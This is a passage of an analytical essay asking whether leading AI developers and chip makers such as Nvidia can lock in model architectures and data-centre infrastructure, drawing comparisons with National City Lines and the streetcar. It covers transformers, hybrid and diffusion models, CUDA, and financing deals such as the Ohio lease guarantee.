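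Suppose a firm can spend its research budget on technology A or B and keeps half the value of any improvement. Next year A will have 200 buyers and B will have 50. Improving A would add 1 point of value per buyer and earn the firm 100 points, while improving B would add 3 points per buyer but earn only 75. The firm improves A, which then attracts more buyers, and the case for working on B gets weaker every year. Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available machines, is a similar process.

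Acemoglu and three co-authors applied this to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Because polluting technologies start ahead, researchers keep improving them. If clean technologies can replace them easily enough, a temporary tax on pollution and subsidy for clean research can permanently shift research toward the clean ones.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson added that profit is only part of what steers technology. People with money and influence persuade others to share their idea of progress, and may favour machines that replace workers even where the gain in output is small. NCL's suppliers are a simpler example of interests shaping technology. The oil companies among them had nothing to gain from helping to pay for a better trolleybus.

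Profit, however, usually reflects what buyers want. If 200 people chose A because they liked it, a firm that works on A is serving them. If the incumbent ignores B, a newcomer can also develop it, as JVC did with the long cassette that Sony neglected. The newcomer may even have more reason to do so. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less than an outsider from an invention that replaces the monopolist's product, because the monopolist gives up profits it already had.

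Acemoglu's argument partly holds despite this objection, since the newcomer faces the same market and may also earn more by improving A. Whether it develops B instead depends on finding enough customers to survive while B is still worse. JVC had them from the start, because many buyers already wanted longer recordings. The objection is strongest where users' needs differ a lot, and weakest where everyone wants the same thing and a firm must lose money for years before B is any good.

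### When a firm decides the outcome

A firm can decide the outcome only if the gains from adoption keep growing until they outweigh the differences between users. The firm must act while gaining the lead still costs little, and it must own enough of the technology to recover its investment. Its rivals must lack the money or foresight to match its offers, and newcomers must be unable to benefit from its existing users. Even then, a government that buys on a large scale or builds the infrastructure for another technology can override the firm's efforts. If the early lead came from such a government, or from who happened to arrive first, the firm may profit from the result or prolong it, but did not cause it.

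GM's contest with the streetcar meets few of these conditions. Buses had most of any advantage they gained from wide use before NCL could have made much difference, and governments were paving the streets they ran on.

The contest between the trolleybus and the diesel bus is a better candidate for lock-in, because GM dropped the trolleybus and financed NCL while the diesel was still new. However, the gain from adoption may not have been strong enough. Wider use would have made trolleybuses cheaper to build and easier to repair, but a line in San Francisco worked well whether or not Kalamazoo had one.

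## Can leading AI developers fix which architecture wins?

Leading developers can help or hinder an architecture, but no single developer seems able to decide which one wins. A model design gains more from wide use than a trolleybus did, because each team that adopts it adds to the software, chips and know-how that the others rely on. That makes lock-in more plausible for AI than it was for transit vehicles. But Google, which invented the dominant design, lost control of it within a few years, and by late 2026 some developers had replaced most of the design's central component while keeping the same chips.

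### How a transformer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent neural networks. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, compares a recurrent network to a conveyor belt. The network processes tokens in order and compresses what it has read so far into one fixed-length summary. Long texts overload the summary, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish.

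A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token and lets each token draw directly on the others through an operation called attention. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful to the token, the key represents the information the token holds, and the value is the information it passes on. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first.

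In the sentence "The city scrapped the streetcar because it was old", the query for "it" might score 2 against "streetcar", 1 against "city" and 0 against "scrapped", ignoring the other words. The standard formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then mixes the three words' values in those proportions, so the new list of numbers for "it" comes mostly from "streetcar". A real model does this many times in parallel, with different queries and keys, and repeats the process over dozens of layers. Most models write autoregressively, predicting one token, adding it to the text and then predicting the next.

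The model can compute all the scores at once by multiplying a table of queries by a table of keys. For 1,000 tokens, the result has a million entries, and no entry depends on any other. GPUs suit this work because their thousands of arithmetic units can do the same operation on different numbers at the same time. The tables are also dense, meaning nearly every entry counts, so the chip spends no time locating the numbers it needs. A recurrent network would have to process the same tokens in 1,000 successive steps, leaving most of the chip idle.

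Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of attention scores. The model also stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a KV cache, which grows as the model writes. Most of the transformer's rivals try to reduce either the number of scores or the size of the cache.

### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but it ran too slowly on ordinary processors to produce impressive results until they tried it on graphics chips (GPUs), which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with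 two processor cores and four GPUs. In Arthur's model, suiting existing chips would give a design a head start towards the lead at which everybody chooses it.

Joshi applies the idea to graph neural networks, which handle data whose parts have known links, such as the atoms in a molecule. The network keeps a list of numbers for each atom and updates it using messages from the atoms bonded to it. Joshi shows that attention is the same operation with every token linked to every other, so a transformer is a kind of graph network.

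An ordinary graph network does far less arithmetic than a transformer, but it has to look up each atom's neighbours and fetch their data from scattered places in memory, which current GPUs do poorly. Joshi says graph networks train orders of magnitude slower than transformers, except on very sparse or enormous graphs.

Suppose a molecule has 1,000 atoms with four bonds each. A graph network needs 4,000 messages, while a transformer needs a million attention scores, or 250 times as many operations. If the chip runs the transformer's dense operations 1,000 times faster than the graph network's sparse ones, the transformer still finishes in a quarter of the time. On a chip that ran both kinds of operation at the same speed, the graph network would finish 250 times faster.

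The word "lottery" makes the transformer's win sound more accidental than it was. According to Joshi, Google designed it partly because recurrent networks trained too slowly on the company's large collections of translated text. So its designers were already looking for something that would scale up well. Joshi also cites evidence that a large enough transformer can learn patterns that graph networks have built in, such as the greater importance of nearby items. If so, the transformer might have won on other chips too, given enough data.

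The human cortex uses differently structured regions for different jobs, while AI developers use much the same transformer for text, images and sound. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, thinks that GPUs made the transformer the easy choice and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. The best evidence for Seol's view is the convolutional network, an earlier design for images. It assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, and it did well with a fraction of the data that later designs needed.

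This advantage matters most when data are scarce, but the leading developers have trained on a large part of the internet. The brain also works under different limits from a data centre, so its layout is weak evidence about which design would do best on any chip people could build.

### Nobody at the wheel?

Google published the transformer in 2017. It also holds a US patent on attention-based networks but doesn't appear to have used it against rivals. OpenAI built its GPT models on the design and released ChatGPT in 2022, before Google had a comparable product. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper have left Google, though at least one later returned.

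Google did not deliberately steer AI towards the transformer. It wanted a better way to train translation systems, and it gave up some control by publishing the design instead of keeping it secret. The transformer's later spread looks more like feedback among people with different aims, none of whom had to plan the result. Chip makers improved matrix arithmetic because transformer developers were buying their chips, programmers wrote software for the design that most people used, and students learned the design that employers wanted.

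Shared ways of measuring progress can have the same effect. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes how researchers abandoned one alternative to autoregression and later returned to it. A diffusion language model starts with noise and refines many tokens at once, as image generators do with pixels. In 2021 and 2022, researchers tried both discrete diffusion, which corrupts the tokens themselves, and continuous diffusion, which turns tokens into lists of numbers and adds noise to those. After 2023, almost all new research was on the discrete version.

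Dieleman, a scientist at Google DeepMind, offers several possible reasons why researchers dropped continuous diffusion for text. After ChatGPT, they cared more about matching autoregressive models than about theoretical elegance. The field also judged designs mainly by how well they predicted text for a given amount of training compute, and a May 2023 study found that a continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than autoregressive models. Dieleman adds that it may have been chance. Any of these could explain the change without a firm having discouraged continuous diffusion.

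By 2026 the continuous version was making a comeback. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively*, from Nvidia's research site, estimates that an updated version needs 20 times as much training compute to match an autoregressive model, or 27 times without one refinement. Two discrete rivals need 14 and 22 times as much. The figures may not be directly comparable, but the drop from 64 to 20 suggests that some of the gap in 2023 came from lack of work on the method. The gap is still large, and because the models improve with scale at about the same rate as autoregressive ones, scaling up both would not close it.

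### Replacing the transformer layer by layer

The rival design that has spread furthest among large models keeps some attention layers and replaces the rest. In Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNets, a modern kind of recurrent network, and the fourth uses attention. The version with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026).

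A Gated DeltaNet keeps a table of fixed size that links keys to values. When a new value arrives, the network checks what the table holds for that key and writes only part of the difference. Suppose the table holds 6 for some key, the new value is 10 and the network writes half the difference. The table then holds 8. Simpler methods would add the new value and get 16, and the errors would accumulate over a long text. A separate gate lets old entries fade. Because the table's size is fixed, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but the table can't store every detail exactly, so the attention layers look up exact details.

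*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to further training of such models, reports that three teams independently settled on three recurrent layers for each attention layer. With equal numbers, the model keeps more of the KV cache than it needs, and with seven to one it starts to forget. At three to one, only a quarter of the layers need a cache, so the memory for it falls to about a quarter. The guide also reports that removing the recurrent layers made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, over 35,000 times worse, while removing the attention layers made it about 82 times worse. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because removing three-quarters of a model's layers breaks it.

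A test that trains each design from scratch is better evidence. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a full-attention model and a Gated DeltaNet hybrid of the same size on the same amount of text. The hybrid did better on eight of nine benchmarks and slightly worse on the other, a coding test, averaging 53.8% against 49.9%. A third model, whose low-compute layers could attend to only the last 128 tokens, averaged 51.2%. The rest of the design came from Qwen3.5, which is itself a hybrid, so the settings may have favoured the hybrid. Even so, replacing most of the attention did not make the model worse overall, and may well have made it better.

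The team then went further with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but activates only 6 billion for each token. It beats its much larger predecessor on eight of fourteen benchmarks, trails by at most 2.6 points on the other six, and took about a ninth of the training compute. These gains can't all be credited to the hybrid layers, because the team changed several other parts at the same time.

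Late in training, the team also switched the remaining attention layers to a sparse version, which scores blocks of earlier text and attends only to the most relevant ones. On texts of a million tokens, the core attention operation ran 7.6 times faster than full attention when reading and 4.9 times faster when writing. No layer in the model now compares every token with every other, so it is debatable whether it is still a transformer.

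Hybrids run on the same Nvidia GPUs as ordinary transformers, but they need specially written software to reach full speed. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote its own low-level software for Gated DeltaNet, which was two to three times as fast as the existing version in one direction of training and about twice as fast in the other. *What Broke & Why* reports that the software such a model needs crashed one training run. A large company can pay programmers to fix such problems, while a small group may give up and go back to attention. Alibaba published its software, so the next team can build on it.

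In the terms of the earlier numerical example, a hybrid is a nearly compatible newcomer. It keeps the chips, the training data and most of the methods, and chatbot users would not notice the change, so it only has to be a little better or cheaper to win. If the transformer does lose its place, it will probably be through hybrids that replace it one component at a time.

### Writing many tokens at once

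Diffusion models are a different kind of rival. Many still use attention, but they don't generate text one token at a time. Diffusion can also be combined with a hybrid design, as in the diffusion version of the Qwen hybrid that *dQwen3.5* describes. Its attention layers process text in both directions, but its recurrent layers still run from left to right because making them bidirectional would require substantial redesign.

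The best-known commercial diffusion models come from Inception, a California start-up. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3 in October 2026. The model is more than 40 times the size of the company's first, scores about three times as high on standard benchmarks and runs just as fast. It beats two cheap, fast models from the leading developers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, on a range of benchmarks.

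| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Diffusion (Google, May 2025) | 857 | Preview only |
| DiffusionGemma (Google, June 2026) | Over 1,000 on one Nvidia H100 chip | Free to download |
| Mercury 2.5 (Inception, September 2026) | 1,107, or 770 in an outside test | $0.75 |
| Mercury 3 (Inception, October 2026) | 1,068 | $0.70, halved at launch |
| GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 | Roughly 130 to 270 | Roughly $0.54 |

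The last row is an estimate. Inception reports a four- to eightfold speed advantage for Mercury 3. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) reports that its launch price was the same as the two rivals' price for input and 35% lower for output. At its standard price, Mercury 3 would therefore cost twice as much as they do for input and about 30% more for output. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) sums up the company's pitch as "speed, not price".

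Measured speeds depend on the test set-up. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports 1,107 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5*, an independent test, measured 770. The same ratio would put Mercury 3 at about 740 tokens a second, still several times as fast as its rivals. Artificial Analysis scored Mercury 2.5 at 12 for intelligence, against a median of 13 for comparable models.

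Diffusion models have not matched the best models in quality. Hiner places Mercury 3 level with the low and middle tiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and thinks diffusion could match the best ones within a year. TinyFish, a start-up, tested Mercury 3 on 50 live web-navigation tasks and reported that it completed half of them, significantly more than OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. With only 50 tasks, the true rate could easily be 14 points higher or lower. *Towards Closing the Autoregressive Gap in Language Modeling*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes diffusion models as historically behind in quality and diversity but catching up.

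GPUs do not hold diffusion back. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) explain in *DiffusionGemma* that an autoregressive model serving one person leaves much of the chip idle between tokens. Their model drafts 256 tokens at a time, which uses more of the chip. This advantage fades on a busy cloud server, where the operator can already fill the chip by handling thousands of requests together, and diffusion can then cost more to run than autoregression.

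This makes the higher training cost hard to recover. Suppose an autoregressive model costs $10 million to train and a diffusion model needs 20 times as much compute to predict text equally well. If the diffusion model saved 20 cents per million tokens, it would have to generate 950 trillion tokens to recover the extra $190 million. But a firm with that much traffic runs busy servers, where the saving may disappear. Diffusion makes more sense for customers who will pay for speed, such as companies that run voice assistants, and for people who run a model on their own computer.

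Google might appear to have held back diffusion as a rival to its existing technology. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, tried Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 and notes that Google announced nothing more about it until DiffusionGemma appeared thirteen months later. By Kenneth Arrow's reasoning about monopolists, Google had less to gain than an outsider from replacing its own product.

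But O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, who work at Google, report that DiffusionGemma's output is worse than that of the ordinary Gemma 4, which is reason enough for a delay. Unlike General Motors, which dropped the trolleybus, Google released its alternative model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

### What the leading developers can do

Incumbents' power comes mainly from scale. Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from about 60% a year earlier, although universities still led in highly cited research. Researchers outside the big firms can propose designs, but few can test them at full size.

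Early tests of a new architecture are fairly cheap. Each model in the Qwen team's comparison activated about 3 billion parameters and was trained on 480 billion tokens. Under the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training one took about 9 × 10²¹ operations. A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 6,000 hours, which costs about $15,000 at $2.50 an hour. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, a start-up or a well-funded university group could run such a test. A flagship that activated 100 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens would take about 2,000 times as much compute, or around $30 million for a single successful run, excluding failed runs and staff.

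Small tests can also mislead. The Qwen team found that one resource-saving design choice barely hurt the model early in training but made it worse later. Another change, dropping the information about word order from the attention layers, made little difference early on, but after the final stages of training the team saw that the altered model more often failed to stop writing. A group that can afford only the early stages would have missed both problems. This kind of knowledge builds up in the firms that train large models, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how theirs work.

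The leaders could therefore influence which architecture wins by never giving a promising design a full-scale run, even without agreeing to do so. A manager who spends $30 million on a familiar design that disappoints is in less trouble than one who spends it on an odd design that fails. If managers at every firm reason this way, a better architecture could go untested at full scale for years without anyone trying to suppress it.

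However, a single firm can start a shift to another architecture. Alibaba had more reason to try than most, because US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, which makes a design that needs less compute more valuable to them. It also did not have to invent Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia had published in 2024. If hybrids turn out clearly better, developers who stick with full attention will pay more to serve their customers than rivals who switch. National City Lines' companies were not free to switch in this way because they were bound by their supply contracts.

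Staff who leave the leading AI developers also take their knowledge with them. Inception lists former staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft on its team, alongside researchers from Stanford, UCLA and Cornell. Llion Jones, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, left Google in 2023 and helped found Sakana AI in Tokyo, which works on alternatives to that architecture. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Such start-ups can raise money for unusual ideas, but the best-funded ones may be the least likely to publish their findings.

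AI agents may make it cheaper to search for new designs. Hiner reports that Inception used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to make Mercury 3 16% faster, on top of the gains its staff had made. Tuning an existing design is easier than inventing one, but slow software is one of the main obstacles to a new architecture, so this could help small teams a lot. Agents could also widen the large firms' lead, because the firms with the most compute can run the most agents and experiments. It is unclear which effect will be larger. Agents would help outsiders most if designs that did well in $15,000 tests usually did well at full size, but the Qwen team's experience suggests that they sometimes don't.

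### How to tell a better design from a locked-in one

If a rival architecture reaches the same quality as the dominant one with less arithmetic but more time, the chips or the software are holding it back, as Joshi thinks they hold back graph networks. Diffusion's training disadvantage of 14 to 27 times, by contrast, is measured in operations, so it would be just as large on a chip that suited diffusion perfectly. Either the method is less efficient at learning from text or researchers have not yet put enough work into it. If the gap keeps shrinking now that more people are working on it, lack of research was a large part of the problem.

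A fair comparison would also tune each design separately. The Qwen team found that its new architecture, together with a new training method, worked best with a larger learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) and larger batches of text than the old architecture. A new design tested with settings chosen for the old one may therefore look worse than it is. Testing at several sizes would also help, since a design that does better at small sizes can do worse at large ones.

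Google trains its models on its own chips, TPUs, and still uses transformers, which is some evidence that the architecture's success does not depend on Nvidia's GPUs. The evidence is limited because TPUs are also built for dense matrix arithmetic. It would be stronger if a developer using a very different kind of chip also chose attention.

The most telling evidence that a firm had steered the outcome would be documents showing that it shelved a rival design for commercial reasons after that design won in internal tests, or a contract that stopped a customer from using other designs. No such contract seems to have surfaced in AI.

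Customers' choices may soon provide evidence as well. Inception's diffusion models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's models, so a company that already uses OpenAI can try Mercury 3 without rewriting its software. If diffusion still remained a niche product, user lock-in would be a poor explanation. More likely, buyers would have tried it and preferred better answers to faster ones.

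## Can chip makers and AI developers lock in the infrastructure?

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has a stronger hold on its market than General Motors had on city transit. It can probably keep small customers for many years and large ones for the length of a contract. Keeping that hold for decades looks much harder, because chips go out of date within a few years, and the land, buildings and power lines that outlast them would mostly work with a rival's chips too.

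### Software for one company's chips

CUDA is the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's GPUs for general calculation. It includes a compiler, which turns a program into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for common jobs such as multiplying tables of numbers. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (Abraham and Okoli, 2026) calls CUDA the de facto standard for machine learning and attributes this partly to lock-in, because code written for CUDA needs significant rewriting before it can run on chips from AMD, Intel or Apple. Portable languages such as OpenCL and SYCL avoid the rewriting, but programs in them often reach only 50 to 80% of the speed of code written for a particular chip.

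Abraham and Okoli doubt that the chips themselves are the obstacle. They found ten basic features common to the designs of four chip makers. They wrote three simple programs that used only those features and ran them on an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. In five of the six tests, the programs ran at least 98% as fast as versions that used the maker's own special features. In the sixth, which added up a long list of numbers on the Nvidia chip, the program ran 62.5% as fast.

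Another of their figures suggests that switching is harder than this makes it look. Their matrix multiplication in ordinary CUDA reached about 9% of the speed of Nvidia's own library on the same chip. Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning such routines for each generation of GPU, and a rival has to do the same work for its own chips before customers get the speed they paid for.

Most AI researchers never write CUDA themselves. They use a higher-level tool such as PyTorch, which calls the libraries for them. Moving to another chip is fairly easy if the rival has a fast version of every routine the model needs. It is harder when a model does something unusual. Alibaba's engineers had trouble with Gated DeltaNet even on Nvidia's own chips.

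### Who can afford to leave

Suppose a rival sells a chip that matches Nvidia's on paper and costs 30% less. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips moves its code to the rival's chips, but the code runs at 70% of the expected speed. The developer now needs 1.43 times as many chips, which also cost $1 billion a year, so it saves nothing. If it then pays engineers $50 million to raise the speed to 95%, its yearly bill falls to $737 million, and it recovers the $50 million in under three months. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips would need 19 years to recover the same amount.

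So CUDA should lock in small customers much more than large ones, and the large ones buy most of the chips. Google and Amazon design their own. Google released the seventh generation of its TPU in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping Trainium3 a month later (Patel and Singh 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Anthropic gets computing power from both companies, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026) by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI, Nvidia's best-known customer, agreed in October 2025 to buy chips from AMD too, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the purchases went ahead.

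Patel and Singh think that GPUs remain the main chips for training, while specialised chips do best on steady, high-volume work. That makes sense, because researchers who train models keep changing their code and would have to keep paying to tune it for a specialised chip. A company that serves one finished model to millions of people runs the same code for months, so it can spread the cost of tuning.

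CUDA's hold on small customers could weaken too. When a large company publishes the routines it has tuned for a rival chip, others can use them for free. Coding agents also make porting easier, since the goal is clearly defined as getting the same answers at least as fast.

Still, Nvidia has kept its lead. GPUs bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, and Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70 to 75% of the market for the rest of the decade. Revenue probably overstates Nvidia's share of the computing, because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's prices for its own TPUs, and much of the work they do hardly shows up as revenue.

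Nvidia's size also helps it get scarce parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to read data quickly, and Patel and Singh describe a shortage of it that began in 2025 and should last at least until the end of 2027. Nvidia had $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts in mid-2026. A rival that can't get this memory can't sell many chips, however good its design and software are. This advantage should shrink as memory makers build more factories, but meanwhile customers who choose Nvidia because it can deliver keep writing code for CUDA.

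### Investing in one's own customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys or rents the supplier's products. NCL's suppliers did this when they bought its stock in return for its business.

Circular financing can be a legitimate deal. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends $8 billion of the money on chips that cost $2 billion to make. The chip maker has spent $4 billion in cash, including the cost of making the chips, and holds shares for which it paid $10 billion. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares, which is a good bargain if the developer succeeds. But the $8 billion counts as sales even if the developer has few paying customers of its own. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

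Cloud companies began investing in their own AI customers before chip makers did on any large scale. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had committed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it contractually and technically harder for a developer to switch clouds.

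Those deals bound the developers less tightly than they might have. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier since 2019, but it gave up exclusivity in the same month as the commission's report because OpenAI wanted more computing than one company could easily supply. Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that Microsoft and Nvidia have since agreed to invest in it as well. A developer that several rich suppliers want as a customer can use the competition between them to negotiate better terms.

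Nvidia and OpenAI have changed their arrangement several times. In September 2025 they signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI built data centres. The announcement, reproduced in Blackridge Research's *OpenAI and NVIDIA Announce Partnership to Develop 10 Gigawatts of NVIDIA Systems*, called Nvidia a "preferred strategic partner", a weaker term than "exclusive". By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was saying the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in a $122 billion funding round, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company spent the money it raised mainly on Nvidia's GPUs.

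### The Ohio guarantee

In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a huge data centre in Ohio. The deal they signed on 17 August was smaller and structured differently. SB Energy, a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has taken a 20-year lease. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantee up to $105 billion on the first phase, which will supply 4.25 gigawatts to the computers themselves. Nvidia also has an option to extend its support to another 3.75 gigawatts.

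*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) compares the guarantee to the one behind a car lease. Nvidia has promised that the buildings will keep a certain value. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must try to find another tenant at the same rent and, if it can't, try to sell the site. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but probably couldn't if it were insolvent. Nvidia's obligations should start in 2028, when the buildings are due to be ready, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*.

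In return, the campus will run only Nvidia's systems. Dina reports that this applies only to the first half of the site. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), by SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, calls Nvidia the exclusive provider at the campus without that limit, and Nvidia's announcement also refers to the whole campus.

In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia explains why it wanted the deal. It calls land, power and buildings the next strategic resource and describes securing them "exclusively for NVIDIA AI factories". If suitable sites are scarce, reserving a gigawatt for Nvidia's chips leaves less capacity for Google's or AMD's. A single site has only a small effect, though. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and the whole Ohio campus would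 be about 5% of that.

Google has used its credit in the same way. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, describes Google's backing for Anthropic's data-centre leases in Kentucky and argues that such support can also give the backer rights to the capacity. The post is a weak source on the details, but company filings reviewed by Cape Fear Advisors confirm the scale. In mid-2026 Google's parent, Alphabet, had $51.4 billion of guarantees and similar support outstanding. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, had $29 billion, and Nvidia had only $3.5 billion. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee may partly have been an attempt to catch up.

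These sums are small next to what the big companies have promised to spend themselves. In its November 2026 financial stability report, the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of obligations that seven technology firms don't record as debt on their balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Cape Fear Advisors puts guarantees for other companies at about 4% of the total, or 7% with Ohio included. The rest is the firms' own leases and purchase contracts.

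The Fed also described a practice that could strengthen Nvidia's position without any exclusive contract. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the Fed observed that GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that their customers pledge as security for loans. GPU makers and the big cloud companies also often take shares in the borrowers. Even without a guarantee, lenders should prefer chips that many other companies would buy second-hand. Nvidia's chips are therefore cheaper to finance because they are already common, which is another increasing return to adoption.

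### Term by term against National City Lines

The Ohio deal's basic trade resembles NCL's. In both, a supplier helped a customer with limited credit expand in return for exclusive business. Nvidia has explained that some leading AI companies need computing faster than their balance sheets and credit records allow, according to 李's article *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

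| | NCL and its suppliers | Nvidia and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | More than $9 million for stock | $30 billion for stock, plus the guarantee of up to $105 billion |
| Stock price | About 25% above the market price in Phillips's case | The price of a wider funding round, with no known premium |
| Exclusivity | All the buses, tyres and fuel the companies needed | All AI systems on at least half of one campus |
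| Length | Ten years in Phillips's case | A 20-year lease, with a guarantee that shrinks over the same period |
| Limits on rival technology | No new vehicles that ran on anything but "gas" | No other maker's AI systems on the site, but no limit on model design |
| If the customer leaves | A buyer had to take over the supply contracts, according to the government | SB Energy must look for a new tenant or buyer before Nvidia pays |

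The comparison is weakest on stock price. NCL's suppliers paid a premium for its stock, but it is hard to find a similar premium in Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI, because investors in a funding round normally all pay the same price. If several of them were also OpenAI's suppliers, the price of the whole round could include a premium for OpenAI's business, but nobody could tell from the price alone.

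Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's lease appears inexpensive relative to Nvidia's sales at the site, unless OpenAI fails early. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that OpenAI fails ten years into the lease, when the guarantee has shrunk to about $52 billion, and that reletting the site covers half of that. Nvidia would then pay $26 billion, which makes the guarantee's expected cost about $6.5 billion. DataCenterNews reports that Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of systems installed there. If Nvidia had sold two generations by then, the guarantee would have an expected cost of about two cents per dollar of sales, compared with roughly five cents for NCL's suppliers. The failure and recovery rates are invented, but they would have to be much worse for the guarantee to look expensive. A failure at the start would be far worse for Nvidia, which could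 owe most of the $105 billion after selling a single generation.

The two cases also differ in how much of the customer's business the supplier gets. NCL's companies signed requirements contracts, so every extra bus they needed came from the same suppliers. Nvidia's exclusivity applies only to one location in Ohio, so OpenAI can put AMD's chips, or its own, in any other building. If OpenAI's needs keep growing, Ohio's share of the total will shrink every year. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI has committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's computing by 2030, so the first phase in Ohio is only about a third of its Nvidia capacity alone.

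Competition between suppliers makes an even bigger difference. GM and Mack agreed to share NCL, while Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are bidding against one another for the same few developers. In the earlier example of two technologies, the owner of A could take the market cheaply only if nobody bid for B, but in AI the owners of B include some of the richest companies in the world.

NCL's companies also usually had their city's transit to themselves, so riders who disliked the bus had no streetcar alternative. An AI developer stuck with overpriced chips would lose customers to a rival with cheaper ones. This competition gives OpenAI a reason, which NCL's managers lacked, to resist exclusive terms.

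Nvidia has a much wider reach than National City Lines (NCL), which ran transit in only about 5% of the cities that had it. Nvidia already supplies most of the world's AI accelerators, so it has less need for exclusive contracts, but they could do more harm if it used them widely.

Nobody who has written about the Ohio deal seems to have compared it with NCL. The usual comparison is with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent phone companies money to buy their equipment and lost heavily when the phone companies failed. The Fed's report also compares the pace of investment to that period. The telecoms comparison helps in judging whether the money will be repaid, but it is little help in judging whether the financing changes which technology wins. The NCL case is more useful for that, because the court papers show suppliers using finance to keep rival products out.

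### Chips that last five years in buildings that last decades

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus drawing 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion. Computers and networking account for $5.6 billion, the building for $2.2 billion and extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. Cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and chip makers now release new models roughly every year.

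If the owner replaced the computers every five years at the same price, it would spend $22.4 billion on them over twenty years and $2.6 billion on the building and power. The building and power, which last the full twenty years, would be about a tenth of the total. The owner would therefore choose its chips again three times during a twenty-year lease, and those later purchases would make up about two-thirds of the total.

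Street railways' most specialised asset, the track, lasted for decades, whereas AI's most specialised assets wear out sooner than its other assets.

| Asset | Rough life | Use to a rival's chips | Use to a different kind of model |
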